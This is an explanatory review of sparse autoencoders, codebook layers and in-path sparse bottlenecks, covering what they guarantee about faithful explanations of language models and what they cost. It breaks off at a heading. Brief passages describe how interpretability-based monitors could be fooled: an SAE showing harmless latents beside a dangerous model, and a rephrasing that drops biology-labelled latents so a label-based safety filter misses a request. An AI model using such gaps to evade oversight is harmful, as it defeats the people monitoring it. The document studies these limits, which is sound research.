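# What a sparse bottleneck inside a neural network does and does not guarantee about explanations of it

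## Background: sparse layers, latents and two kinds of faithfulness

A sparse bottleneck is a layer in a neural network that has many units but allows only a few to be active on any one input. Researchers build such layers to make networks easier to explain. A network normally works with long lists of numbers, most of which are nonzero and few of which have an obvious meaning. A sparse layer turns such a list into a few active units, and a person or another model can attach a description to each unit, such as "months of the year". Each unit is called a *latent*, and its description is called a *label*.

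Researchers usually fit a sparse layer to an already trained network. In this post-hoc approach, the layer only describes what the network computes, and the network does not use it. The alternative is to put the sparse layer inside the network as an in-path bottleneck, so that later layers compute from its output. An explanation that cites the bottleneck's latents then cites real parts of the computation. However, the latents' labels can still be wrong, and information can still reach the output by a route that avoids the bottleneck.

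Both approaches belong to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys the field and covers networks with built-in sparsity under their own heading, interpretability by design.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network transforms its input in steps. Each step multiplies a list of numbers by learned weights, adds constants, and usually applies a simple nonlinear rule such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each position in the resulting list is a neuron, the number there is its activation, and the whole list is the activation vector. The activation vector of a layer with $d$ neurons is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and a direction in that space can represent a property of the input. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding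 in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction. If the activation vector reaches far along this direction, the network is representing the input as strongly involving fur.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a running sum to which every layer adds its result. Attention layers move information between tokens by reading from the stream at one token and writing to the stream at another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each token separately. It reads the stream, passes it through a wide row of neurons, and adds the result back. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score,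 called a logit, for each token that could come next.

Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it, but the stream has limited capacity. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a fifty-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

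### Superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so no short label fits them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that becomes active for the name of a city in one text, and for a date or a piece of program code in another.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed an explanation. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. The interference is small if features are sparse, meaning that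 few are active at once.

Elhage and colleagues drew their evidence from tiny networks with synthetic data. In one experiment, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They were unsure how much of this would carry over to real networks. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence from real networks now ample.

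Ivanitskiy and colleagues also use colours to show why sparsity matters for undoing superposition. They represent red, green and blue as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, then lands on the same point as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If at most two of the three primaries may be present, that point can only mean dark red. They also prove more general results of this kind. For on-or-off features whose directions are spread as evenly as possible in $d$ dimensions, a simple decoder finds exactly which features are active as long as no more than about $\sqrt{d}$ of them are.

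A sparse layer always produces a sparse description, whether or not the thing described was sparse. In the colour example, a decoder that assumes sparsity will return dark red even if the input really was salmon.

### From a vector to a few latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition by learning the directions from data. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use this form:

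$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, which has $d$ entries, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset. The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes a score for each of $n$ latents, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. TopK keeps the $K$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds one direction per latent. It multiplies each direction by its latent's score and sums them to give $\hat{x}$, an approximate copy of $x$. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the remainder term.

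Earlier SAEs used ReLU instead of TopK and added a penalty on the total size of the latents. The penalty encourages sparsity but also shrinks every active latent towards zero, which TopK avoids. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) fitted SAEs of this earlier kind to small models.

To illustrate the steps with an invented example, take the vector $x = (2, 0.1, 1)$, four latents, no offset and $K = 2$. Let each latent's score be the dot product of $x$ with that latent's direction.

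| Latent | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −1.12 | 0 |

Two latents remain nonzero, so the decoder returns $2 \times (1,0,0) + 1 \times (0,0,1) = (2, 0, 1)$. The remainder term is $(0, 0.1, 0)$.

In real models the remainder is often substantial. Gao and colleagues fitted an SAE with 16 million latents to GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations. The resulting loss was about that expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The latents do not simply duplicate individual neurons, however. *Scaling Monosemanticity* compared a random set of latents from an SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet with the best-matching neuron for each, and found almost no resemblance in meaning.

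A codebook layer works by a similar rule. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, store a library of vectors $c_1, \dots, c_C$, called codes, and compare the activation vector $a$ with each by cosine similarity, which measures direction and ignores length:

$$\text{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{|a|\,|c_i|}, \qquad a \;\rightarrow\; \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

The set $S$ contains the $k$ most similar codes, and their plain sum replaces $a$. With the four directions above as codes, the similarities are 0.89, 0.04, 0.45 and −0.50. The rule again picks codes 1 and 3, but the output is now $(1, 0, 1)$, so it no longer shows that the first component was twice as strong as the third. Training can lengthen or shorten a code, but each code contributes the same amount every time it is active. Tamkin and colleagues place the codebooks after attention heads or MLP blocks, before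 the result enters the residual stream, and fine-tune the whole network with them in place. Their codes are therefore in-path, whereas the SAEs of Gao and colleagues are post-hoc.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a text generator trained separately on human-written explanations and then attached to a classifier will produce explanations that sound right, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the classifier decided. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In this situation, a plausible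 but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights coincide with correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

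Jacovi and Goldberg make two other points that apply directly to in-path bottlenecks. First, they warn that "inherent interpretability" is only a claim until someone proves it, and that models built to be interpretable must face the same tests as post-hoc methods. Attention weights were once considered inherently interpretable, until several studies cast doubt on this. Second, they argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it will always depart from what the model did on some inputs, and the useful question is how far and on which inputs.

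The distinction still matters for the newest methods, such as natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation vector in words and then rebuild the vector from those words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that people may readily believe a description in which the model chooses to phrase bad news gently, even if that description misrepresents what the model computed. Training could also produce the reverse, a private vocabulary that no human can read but that allows the vector to be rebuilt perfectly.

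### Five conditions for a faithful explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg left the formal definition of faithfulness open. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer one that suits sparse layers well. They work at Guide Labs, whose own language model, Steerling-8B, fits the definition because it has a layer of labelled concepts just before its output. The definition starts by treating a concept as a pair, made up of a variable that the model computes with, such as a latent, and the text that a person sees, which consists of a short label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words.

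The invented example can carry the definition. Say that latent 1 has the label "sports" and latent 3 the label "past tense", and that the logit for the next token "plays" is the dot product of the activation vector with $(1.5, 2, -0.5)$. Madsen and colleagues write a logit as the sum of each concept's contribution plus whatever no concept accounts for:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Latent 1 contributes $2 \times 1.5 = 3$, latent 3 contributes $1 \times (-0.5) = -0.5$, and the remainder term contributes $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$, for a total of 2.7. An explanation of the form "sports raised this logit by 3 and past tense lowered it by 0.5" has to meet five conditions.

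1. *Nativeness.* The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output. Latent 1 meets this condition if the model computes the logit from the latents. It fails if the model computes from $x$ while an SAE describes $x$ on the side.
2. *Agreement.* The explanation predicts what an edit will do before anyone makes the edit. Setting latent 1 to zero should lower the logit by 3, and the change in an actual run has to match that prediction within a stated tolerance.
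3. *Validity.* The edit is of a kind that training has prepared the model for. If latent 1 ranges from 0 to 5 in ordinary use, setting it to zero is a fair test. Setting it to 200 mostly reveals how the model extrapolates.
4. *Interpretation.* The label correctly describes what the variable encodes.
5. *Coverage.* The labelled variables together account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest openly. Here they account for 2.5 of 2.7, or about 93%.

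Nativeness, agreement and validity make up causal faithfulness. Interpretation and coverage make up semantic faithfulness. Swapping the labels "sports" and "past tense" in the example changes none of the numbers, so all three causal conditions still hold, but the explanation is now false. Madsen and colleagues give a subtler case, in which a variable labelled "sports" also encodes hidden information about gender. The explanation correctly predicts the effect of editing the variable, but a reader who sees only the word "sports" will misunderstand what the edit changed.

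Coverage fits a little awkwardly in the semantic group, since one can compute it without reading any labels. Interpretation raises a harder problem, because checking a label requires someone to judge what the latent responds to, and Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement because it measures plausibility. A test of labels can easily reward descriptions that only sound right.

The definition is also relative to a particular kind of explanation, family of edits, tolerance and coverage threshold. Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that meeting it does not make the whole model understandable. A fairly opaque model could meet it if the tolerance were loose enough and the coverage threshold low enough.

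Madsen and colleagues also argue that post-hoc SAEs violate agreement, because a latent can help to rebuild an activation without having any causal role. This is too strong if it is a claim about every latent. Cunningham and colleagues found an SAE latent that was active on apostrophes, and when they removed its contribution from the residual stream, the logit for "s" dropped the most, as expected. But a post-hoc SAE doesn't guarantee that its latents have causal roles, so each one needs its own test. The usual evidence for a latent's label is that it predicts when the latent is active on new text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that this evidence shows a correlation, and that establishing a causal role requires an intervention.

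### Three meanings of "feature"

Much of the literature calls latents "features", which obscures the same distinction. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou et al., 2026) separates three uses of the word. Representational features are the directions an SAE learns from activations. Computational features are the active components that the model's later computation causally depends on. Conceptual features are properties of the data, such as being a noun.

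According to Mack and colleagues, people who use post-hoc tools treat representational features as a stand-in for conceptual ones and hope to recover the computational ones too. An SAE direction can line up with nouns without the model computing with it, though people tend to conclude from the match that the model does. The usual tests check only one relationship at a time. Probes compare directions with properties of the data, while ablations (runs with a component removed) compare directions with the model's behaviour.

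Mack and colleagues start instead from computational features. Their ParityTransformer, a model about the size of GPT-2, has a sparse layer before every MLP, and each MLP computes only from the latents that this layer keeps. They treat whether those latents also match conceptual features as an empirical question. The match could fail even with a perfect labelling method, because a network need not compute with properties that people have words for. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues declined to define features as human-understandable concepts in their work on superposition. They noted that if a protein-folding model such as AlphaFold discovered an important chemical structure, people might not understand it at first.

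## What is guaranteed when the model computes through the latents

A post-hoc SAE does not change the model, so the later layers still receive the whole activation vector $x = \hat{x} + r$, where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $r$ is the remainder. Their outputs depend on both $\hat{x}$ and $r$, but an explanation that cites only latents leaves out $r$.

As a result, two inputs can have identical latents and different outputs. In the invented example, the vector $(2, 0.1, 1)$ gives the token "plays" a logit of 2.7. The vector $(2, -0.3, 1)$ gives latents 1 and 3 the same values, but the logit is 1.9. The two vectors differ only in the remainder, so no explanation in terms of the latents can account for the difference in logits.

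### Splicing the reconstruction into the model

To measure how much the remainder matters, researchers run the model on $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and compare its loss with that of the untouched model. This is called splicing, and Gao and colleagues did it with GPT-4. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token. It is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2 (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

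When Cunningham and colleagues spliced an SAE into layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a small language model, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss in nats, so the loss rose by 0.47 nats. Splicing SAEs into several layers at once raises the loss much more. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured a loss of 2.60 nats in Llama-3.1-8B with one SAE, 3.55 with three and 9.88 with five. A model that ignored the context and predicted each token by how common it is would have a lower loss than Llama with five SAEs.

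Part of the damage comes from sparsity itself. With $K$ active latents, a reconstruction combines only $K$ directions, while even a small model such as GPT-2 has activation vectors with 768 dimensions. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* that this limits how well a sparse layer can copy an MLP when $K$ is small. They let each active unit select a whole linear map instead of a single direction. This copies MLPs more accurately at the same sparsity, but the selected maps act on dense hidden units, so the few active units alone no longer determine the layer's output.

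The usual training objective also contributes. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that squared error measures the size of a discrepancy, not how much it affects the model's output. An SAE can therefore use much of its capacity on directions that hardly affect the output and miss a small component that does.

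Later layers can amplify a small reconstruction error. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, spliced SAEs into Llama-3-8B at eight depths, one at a time. Splicing at layer 4 raised the loss from 5.3 bits to 15.7, close to the 17 bits of a uniform random guess, while splicing at layer 30 raised it only to 6.2. To separate poor reconstruction from amplification, they compared the original and spliced runs at the splice and after each later block. For splices at layers 4 and 8, the runs already differed there and diverged much further within a block or two. For splices at layers 24 to 30, the difference started small and barely grew.

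The experimental set-up may partly explain why this trend is so steep. Chen and colleagues report 2.60 nats, or about 3.75 bits, for one SAE at layer 16 of a closely related model, whereas Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal report 10.7 bits at layer 16. They smooth the model's predictions, which can add at most one bit, and apply the same TopK rule to every SAE, whatever rule its developers used in training. The texts and possibly the SAEs also differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable. In GPT-2 Small, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found much less dependence on depth.

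### Training the sparse layer on the model's output

One way to reduce splicing loss is to train the SAE for it. Braun and colleagues froze GPT-2 small, inserted an SAE into its residual stream, and trained only the SAE, with this loss:

$$L = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Here $y$ is the original model's probability distribution over next tokens and $\hat{y}$ is the distribution with the SAE in place. The KL divergence is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more. The second term is the sparsity penalty of earlier SAEs. This loss does not require $\hat{x}$ to resemble $x$.

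They compared three SAEs at layer 6 that raised the loss by similar amounts:

| What the SAE learns to match | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at its own layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and activations at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The output-trained SAE needed fewer than half as many active latents as the standard one. But Braun and colleagues worried that it might reach the right output through a different computation, for example by using a transformation in a later layer that the original model uses for something else. Two results supported this worry. Activations at later layers were much further from the originals than with a standard SAE. Training again from a different random seed also produced quite different latents, so many sets of latents can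 apparently yield the same output.

To address this, the third SAE's loss also penalises differences from the original activations at every later layer. The added penalty brought the later activations close to those of a standard SAE and made the latents consistent across seeds. Automated interpretation scores were no worse than those of standard SAEs.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence of the problem. They replaced all four MLPs of a 67-million-parameter language model with transcoders, which are sparse layers that predict an MLP's output from its input. They trained the transcoders on the model's output in two settings. In one, each transcoder received the original model's activations. In the other, each received activations that already contained earlier transcoders' errors. A transcoder that copied its MLP exactly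 would perform about equally well in both settings.

In the setting they were trained in, the best transcoders of the first kind raised the loss by only 0.18, and the best of the second kind by 0.32. In the other setting, the first kind raised it by 2.9 to 3.5 and the second by 1.6 to 2.2. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders trained on each other's errors had learned to compensate for them, and so no longer approximated each MLP separately. Transcoders trained one at a time raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when run alone, but by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four ran together.

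A low splicing loss is therefore weak evidence that the latents describe the original model's computation. Oldfield and colleagues rightly call a similar loss only "some evidence" of faithfulness. But if someone deploys the model with the transcoders in place, the compensation is part of how the deployed model works, so it is no longer a defect of the explanation.

### Adapting the model to the sparse layer

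Chen and colleagues did the reverse and trained the model around a finished SAE. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves each weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that a layer computes

$$Wx + ABx$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The objective is again the KL divergence between the original model's output and the output with the SAE inserted.

With 15 million tokens of training text, this closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap for SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, leaving gaps of 0.01 to 0.17 nats. Adapting only the layer immediately after the SAE achieved 88% of the reduction from adapting all later layers. The average loss improved, but the loss got worse on 37% of tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, Gemma-2-2B scored 49.3% originally, 44.2% with the SAE inserted, and 45.8% after adaptation.

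The gains were much larger with several SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B:

| SAEs inserted | Loss before adaptation (nats) | Loss after adaptation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 7 | 7.83 | 2.78 |
| 15 | 11.00 | 5.78 |

In the Gemma Scope experiments, Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE. The earlier layers and the SAE were unchanged, so each latent's activation on any given text stayed the same. Adaptation changed how the later layers used the latents, but an incorrect description of when a latent was active remained just as incorrect.

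An adapted model is also a different model, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may rule out their method for some applications. They checked for the problem that Braun and colleagues had raised and found that activations after the SAE moved slightly closer to those of the original model. This average result is reassuring, but it doesn't establish that the two models reach any particular answer in the same way. Someone who wants to know why the original Gemma gave an answer would still have to test the explanation on that model.

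Whether the SAE stays in the model after training matters just as much. *Resa* (2025) describes a method that adapts a model around a frozen SAE, with the same kind of objective, to transfer reasoning patterns from another model. The method then removes the SAE before the model is used. The finished model computes from ordinary activations, so its relation to the SAE is post-hoc again.

The same applies to SAE regularisation, in which the model and its SAEs train together from the start. The training loss adds each SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity penalty to the usual prediction loss, which pushes the model towards activations that a sparse layer can describe. The reconstruction error has to be relative to the size of the activations, or the model could reduce it by shrinking them. Chen and colleagues cite two projects that lowered splicing loss this way, both in toy settings. One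 used a four-layer model that predicted Shakespeare's text character by character, with SAEs before and after every block. But the added loss terms don't by themselves put the SAEs in the forward pass, so the model may be easier to describe without computing its predictions from the latents.

### The formal guarantee

The guarantee requires the sparse layer to stay in place and everything after it to compute from its latents. Let $t$ be an input text and let $e$ be the part of the model up to and including the sparse layer. Let $z = e(t)$ be the values of the latents at every token position, and let $g$ be the rest of the model. If no other route leads from the text to the output, the whole model is

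$$f(t) = g(e(t))$$

Two things follow. The first is that equal latents give equal outputs:

$$e(t) = e(t') \;\Rightarrow\; f(t) = f(t')$$

The second guarantee is that setting the latents to new values $z^*$ gives exactly the output $g(z^*)$. This is the model's own response to those values, with no reconstruction error, because the model always computes its output from the latents alone.

With a post-hoc SAE, even the meaning of an edit is ambiguous, because the experimenter can replace $\hat{x}$ with an edited reconstruction $\hat{x}^*$ and either keep the remainder $r$ or drop it. The later layers generally respond differently to $\hat{x}^* + r$ and $\hat{x}^*$. In the invented example, switching off latent 1 lowers the logit from 2.7 to −0.3 with the remainder and from 2.5 to −0.5 without it. The drop is 3 in both cases only because the logit in this example is a linear function. With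 nonlinear layers between the edit and the logit, the size of the drop can differ too.

If everything the model computes must pass through the bottleneck, then whenever the model behaves differently on two texts, the latents must differ somewhere. Suppose such a model writes secure code for one customer and insecure code for another. An investigator can look for the cause in the latents, because it must pass through them. With a post-hoc SAE, the whole difference could lie in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

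However, $z$ includes the exact value of every latent, while most explanations mention only which latents are active. Two texts can activate the same latents at different strengths and get different outputs without violating the guarantee. In a codebook layer, by contrast, each code contributes the same vector whenever it is active, so the set of active codes at each position fully determines what the layer passes on.

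### Exchanging the names of two latents

Swapping the labels "sports" and "past tense" in the invented example left every number unchanged. The same is true of any in-path bottleneck and any rearrangement of the labels, even a random one, because labels do not appear in $f(t) = g(e(t))$. Any statement that follows from the guarantee alone is therefore equally true under the correct labelling and a rearranged one, so the guarantee cannot establish that a labelling is correct.

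Telling the two labellings apart requires comparing the labels with what the latents do. One test is whether texts about sports activate latent 1, and another is whether raising latent 3 makes the model write in the past tense. These empirical tests have their own weaknesses. For instance, SAEs fitted to models with random weights can get automated interpretation scores similar to those for trained models. The second test is still necessary when the layer is in the forward pass, though it is cleaner because an edit then has an unambiguous effect.

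The guarantee doesn't make $e$ or $g$ simple either. A bottleneck just before the output makes $g$ short, perhaps a single matrix, but then nearly the whole model is in $e$, and an explanation that starts from the latents doesn't cover how the model computed them. If the bottleneck is near the input, $e$ is short but nearly the whole model is in $g$.

Computing through sparse latents does not guarantee an informative explanation. Braun and colleagues note that a sufficiently large SAE could give every data point its own latent. If an in-path layer did this for a finite collection of texts, with exactly one latent active for each text, it would be as sparse as possible and the output would depend only on the latents. One could label every latent correctly, as "active on this particular text", but the explanation would be a lookup table, with no information about what the texts have in common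 or how the model would treat a new one.

### Formal bounds for post-hoc SAEs

Since post-hoc SAEs lack this guarantee, some researchers have tried to prove limits on how far they can depart from the model. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal offer a certificate that uses a spliced SAE to bound the loss of the original model $M$ on new text. They first run calibration text through the SAE and collect every latent that is ever among the $K$ largest. This collection is the pool $G$. They then consider a spliced model $h_G$ that can use only latents from the pool, and prove that

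$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

Here $R$ is the expected loss on new text, $\epsilon$ is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the spliced model with all its latents, and $\eta$ is the probability that a new text needs a latent outside the pool. Restricting the SAE to the pool changes nothing unless the text needs such a latent, in which case the loss can change by at most $\Delta$, the width of the loss's range. Averaging the model's predictions with a uniform guess over the vocabulary keeps that range finite.

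The theorem replaces these three quantities with measurements on $N$ held-out sequences and adds a margin for sampling error. For a failure probability of $p$, the margin is

$$2\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/p)}{2N}} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(6/p)}{2N}}$$

The proof assumes that the model and the SAE stay fixed, that the calibration text is separate from the evaluation text, and that the evaluation sequences are independent draws from the same distribution as the new text. It therefore doesn't cover different kinds of text or adversarial inputs.

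For Llama-3-8B with an SAE at layer 30, the spliced loss of 6.2 bits, the gap of 0.9 bits and the small pool term add up to 7.2 bits. With 10,000 sequences, the margin raises the certificate to 7.9 bits. A direct bound on the original model, without the SAE, gives 5.5 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that the direct bound is better for bounding the original model's loss. They use the certificate to test whether the SAE preserves enough of the model's predictive behaviour for the bound to be informative, meaning below the 17 bits of a uniform guess.

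Passing the certificate does not require the spliced model to match the original closely. An SAE at layer 20 passes even though, with it in place, the model's most likely next token matches the original's only 36% of the time. At layers 4 to 16, the certificate fails no matter how much evaluation text is used. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also exclude the meaning and causal role of individual latents from their claim, and swapping the latents' labels would not change any term in the bound. For a model that already computes through its sparse layer, the original and the spliced model are the same, so $\epsilon$ is zero and does not need to be measured. The bound then reduces to the loss of the pool-restricted model plus the pool term and the sampling margin.

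Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a different kind of result, which covers a whole region of activation vectors. They build the region from the activations of a sentence and its paraphrases. They call an SAE $\delta$-equivalent to the model on this region if every coordinate of $\hat{x}$ stays within $\delta$ of the same coordinate of $x$ throughout the region. Their soundness result guarantees that when their algorithm confirms a value of $\delta$ for a box-shaped region, the bound holds at every point inside, including untested ones.

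The result applies to one layer and one neighbourhood at a time. It bounds the error in the activations, but later layers could still amplify that error. Ladner and Althoff found that this error grows with depth in GPT-2, while Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that their certificate for GPT-2 depends little on depth. The size of an activation error is evidently different from its effect on the output. Retraining the SAE at layer 6 with the verification target in its loss cut the certified bound by about 90%.

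An in-path layer doesn't need a small $\delta$. The guarantee holds even if the layer discards most of its input, because the later layers use only what it keeps. Ladner and Althoff imagine an SAE whose same few harmless latents are active on every input. Such an SAE would look perfectly stable but be useless if it only ran alongside a dangerous model. This particular deception would be impossible if the model computed through the SAE, because latents that never changed in value would force the output never to change either.

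Their findings on stability do carry over to an in-path bottleneck, which could be just as unstable. After retraining, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest latents that the latent would stay in the top 20 throughout the region. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next token changed in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym. In one of their examples, on Gemma 2 2B, the request is about how to culture a sample with laboratory equipment, and four of the eight strongest latents have biological labels. They searched the region around the sentence and found a point where all four drop out of the top eight. The point is an activation vector and may not correspond to any real sentence. But if a rephrasing did have this effect on an in-path layer, the latents would correctly reflect a change in the computation, and a safety filter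 that looked for those labels would still miss the request.

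## Models built with sparse layers inside, and what the sparsity costs

Several language models compute through sparse latents, but they differ in what they make sparse. Tamkin and colleagues replace the output of each attention head or MLP with a sum of codes. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) makes the hidden state sparse, which is the vector that one layer passes to the next. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) widens the MLP and lets only a few of its neurons be active. The ParityTransformer of Mack and colleagues filters each MLP's input.

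| Design | What is sparse | Latents | Active per token | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook (attention version) | Output of each attention head | 10,000 per head | 8 or 64 per head | Finished dense model |
| TopK language model | Hidden state, except in the last two layers | 1,024 or 2,048 per layer | 64 per layer | Random weights |
| Sparse Transformer | Neurons of each MLP | 8,192 per layer | 8 per layer | Random weights |
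| ParityTransformer (two-level version) | Input of each MLP | 32,768 per layer | 48 per layer | Random weights |

"Dense" here means an ordinary model without the sparse layer. Most of these designs let some information reach the output without passing through the sparse layer, so the formal guarantee covers what passes through that layer but doesn't automatically extend to the whole model.

### Codes after every attention head

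Tamkin and colleagues built their largest model by fine-tuning Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, on the WikiText-103 dataset of Wikipedia articles. Each head has its own codebook. Codes are chosen by cosine similarity, and their sum goes to the matrix that writes the head's result into the residual stream. A separate version has codebooks after the MLPs instead.

This is a tight bottleneck. Each head chooses 8 codes out of 10,000, which conveys at most 91 bits, so the 16 heads of a layer together pass on at most 1,456 bits per token, compared with the 16,384 bits in a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers.

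Training a codebook layer is difficult because picking the most similar codes is a discrete choice. A tiny change in the input usually doesn't change which codes are picked, so earlier layers can't learn from ordinary gradients. Tamkin and colleagues use the straight-through estimator, which passes gradients to earlier layers as if the codebook had copied its input. The chosen codes also receive gradients, but the others receive none.

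The other problem is that cosine similarity ignores length, so nothing in the selection rule stops codes from growing until training becomes unstable. Tamkin and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction term to the usual prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,\text{MSE}\big(\mathcal{C}(x),\ \text{stop-gradient}(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the codebook's input, $\mathcal{C}(x)$ is its output, and $\lambda$ is 1. The stop-gradient treats $x$ as a constant, so the term pulls the codes towards the activations but not the reverse. Tamkin and colleagues found that pulling the activations towards the codes would damage the model.

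The cost depends heavily on where the codebooks go and how many codes are active:

| Model | Loss (nats) | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 410M parameters | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| Dense, 160M parameters | 2.72 | 46.8% |
| Attention codebooks, $k = 8$ | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| Attention codebooks, $k = 64$ | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| MLP codebooks, $k = 100$ | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| MLP codebooks in 16 groups, $k = 64$ | 2.57 | 48.5% |

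Tamkin and colleagues call the degradation in performance modest. For the version they analyse, with 8 codes per head, it is as large as the gap between a 410M-parameter model and a 160M-parameter one. MLP codebooks degraded performance more, and raising $k$ brought diminishing returns. Splitting the MLP's output into 16 chunks, each with its own smaller codebook, helped more. In a one-layer model trained on children's stories, however, MLP codebooks caused no measurable degradation.

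The model performs much better when all its weights can adapt to the codebooks. Tamkin and colleagues also froze the 410M model and trained only the attention codebooks to reconstruct its activations, which is close to inserting a post-hoc layer at every depth. Next-token accuracy was 28%, compared with 46% when they trained the whole model. Training the frozen model's codebooks on the prediction loss gave 31%, and training the whole model from random weights gave 39%.

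A model can get much worse at a particular skill while its average loss rises only slightly. In another experiment, Tamkin and colleagues trained four-layer models on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, where each state may be followed by only 10 others. The dense model produced valid transitions 97% of the time. With codebooks on both attention and MLPs and one active code in each, the loss rose only from 1.18 to 1.27, but valid transitions fell to 64%. With 128 active codes, 96% of transitions were valid. Tamkin and colleagues chose the one-code model for their detailed analysis, so the clearest codes in their work come from a model that produces invalid transitions over a third of the time.

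Codebooks also slow the model down, because each one compares its input with thousands of codes. The 410M codebook model generated text at under a third of the original speed. A fast search library raised that to about half. Many codes also go unused. In the one-code model, the first MLP codebook used only 11 of its 10,000 codes, but starting with fewer codes lowered accuracy.

### Sparse hidden states

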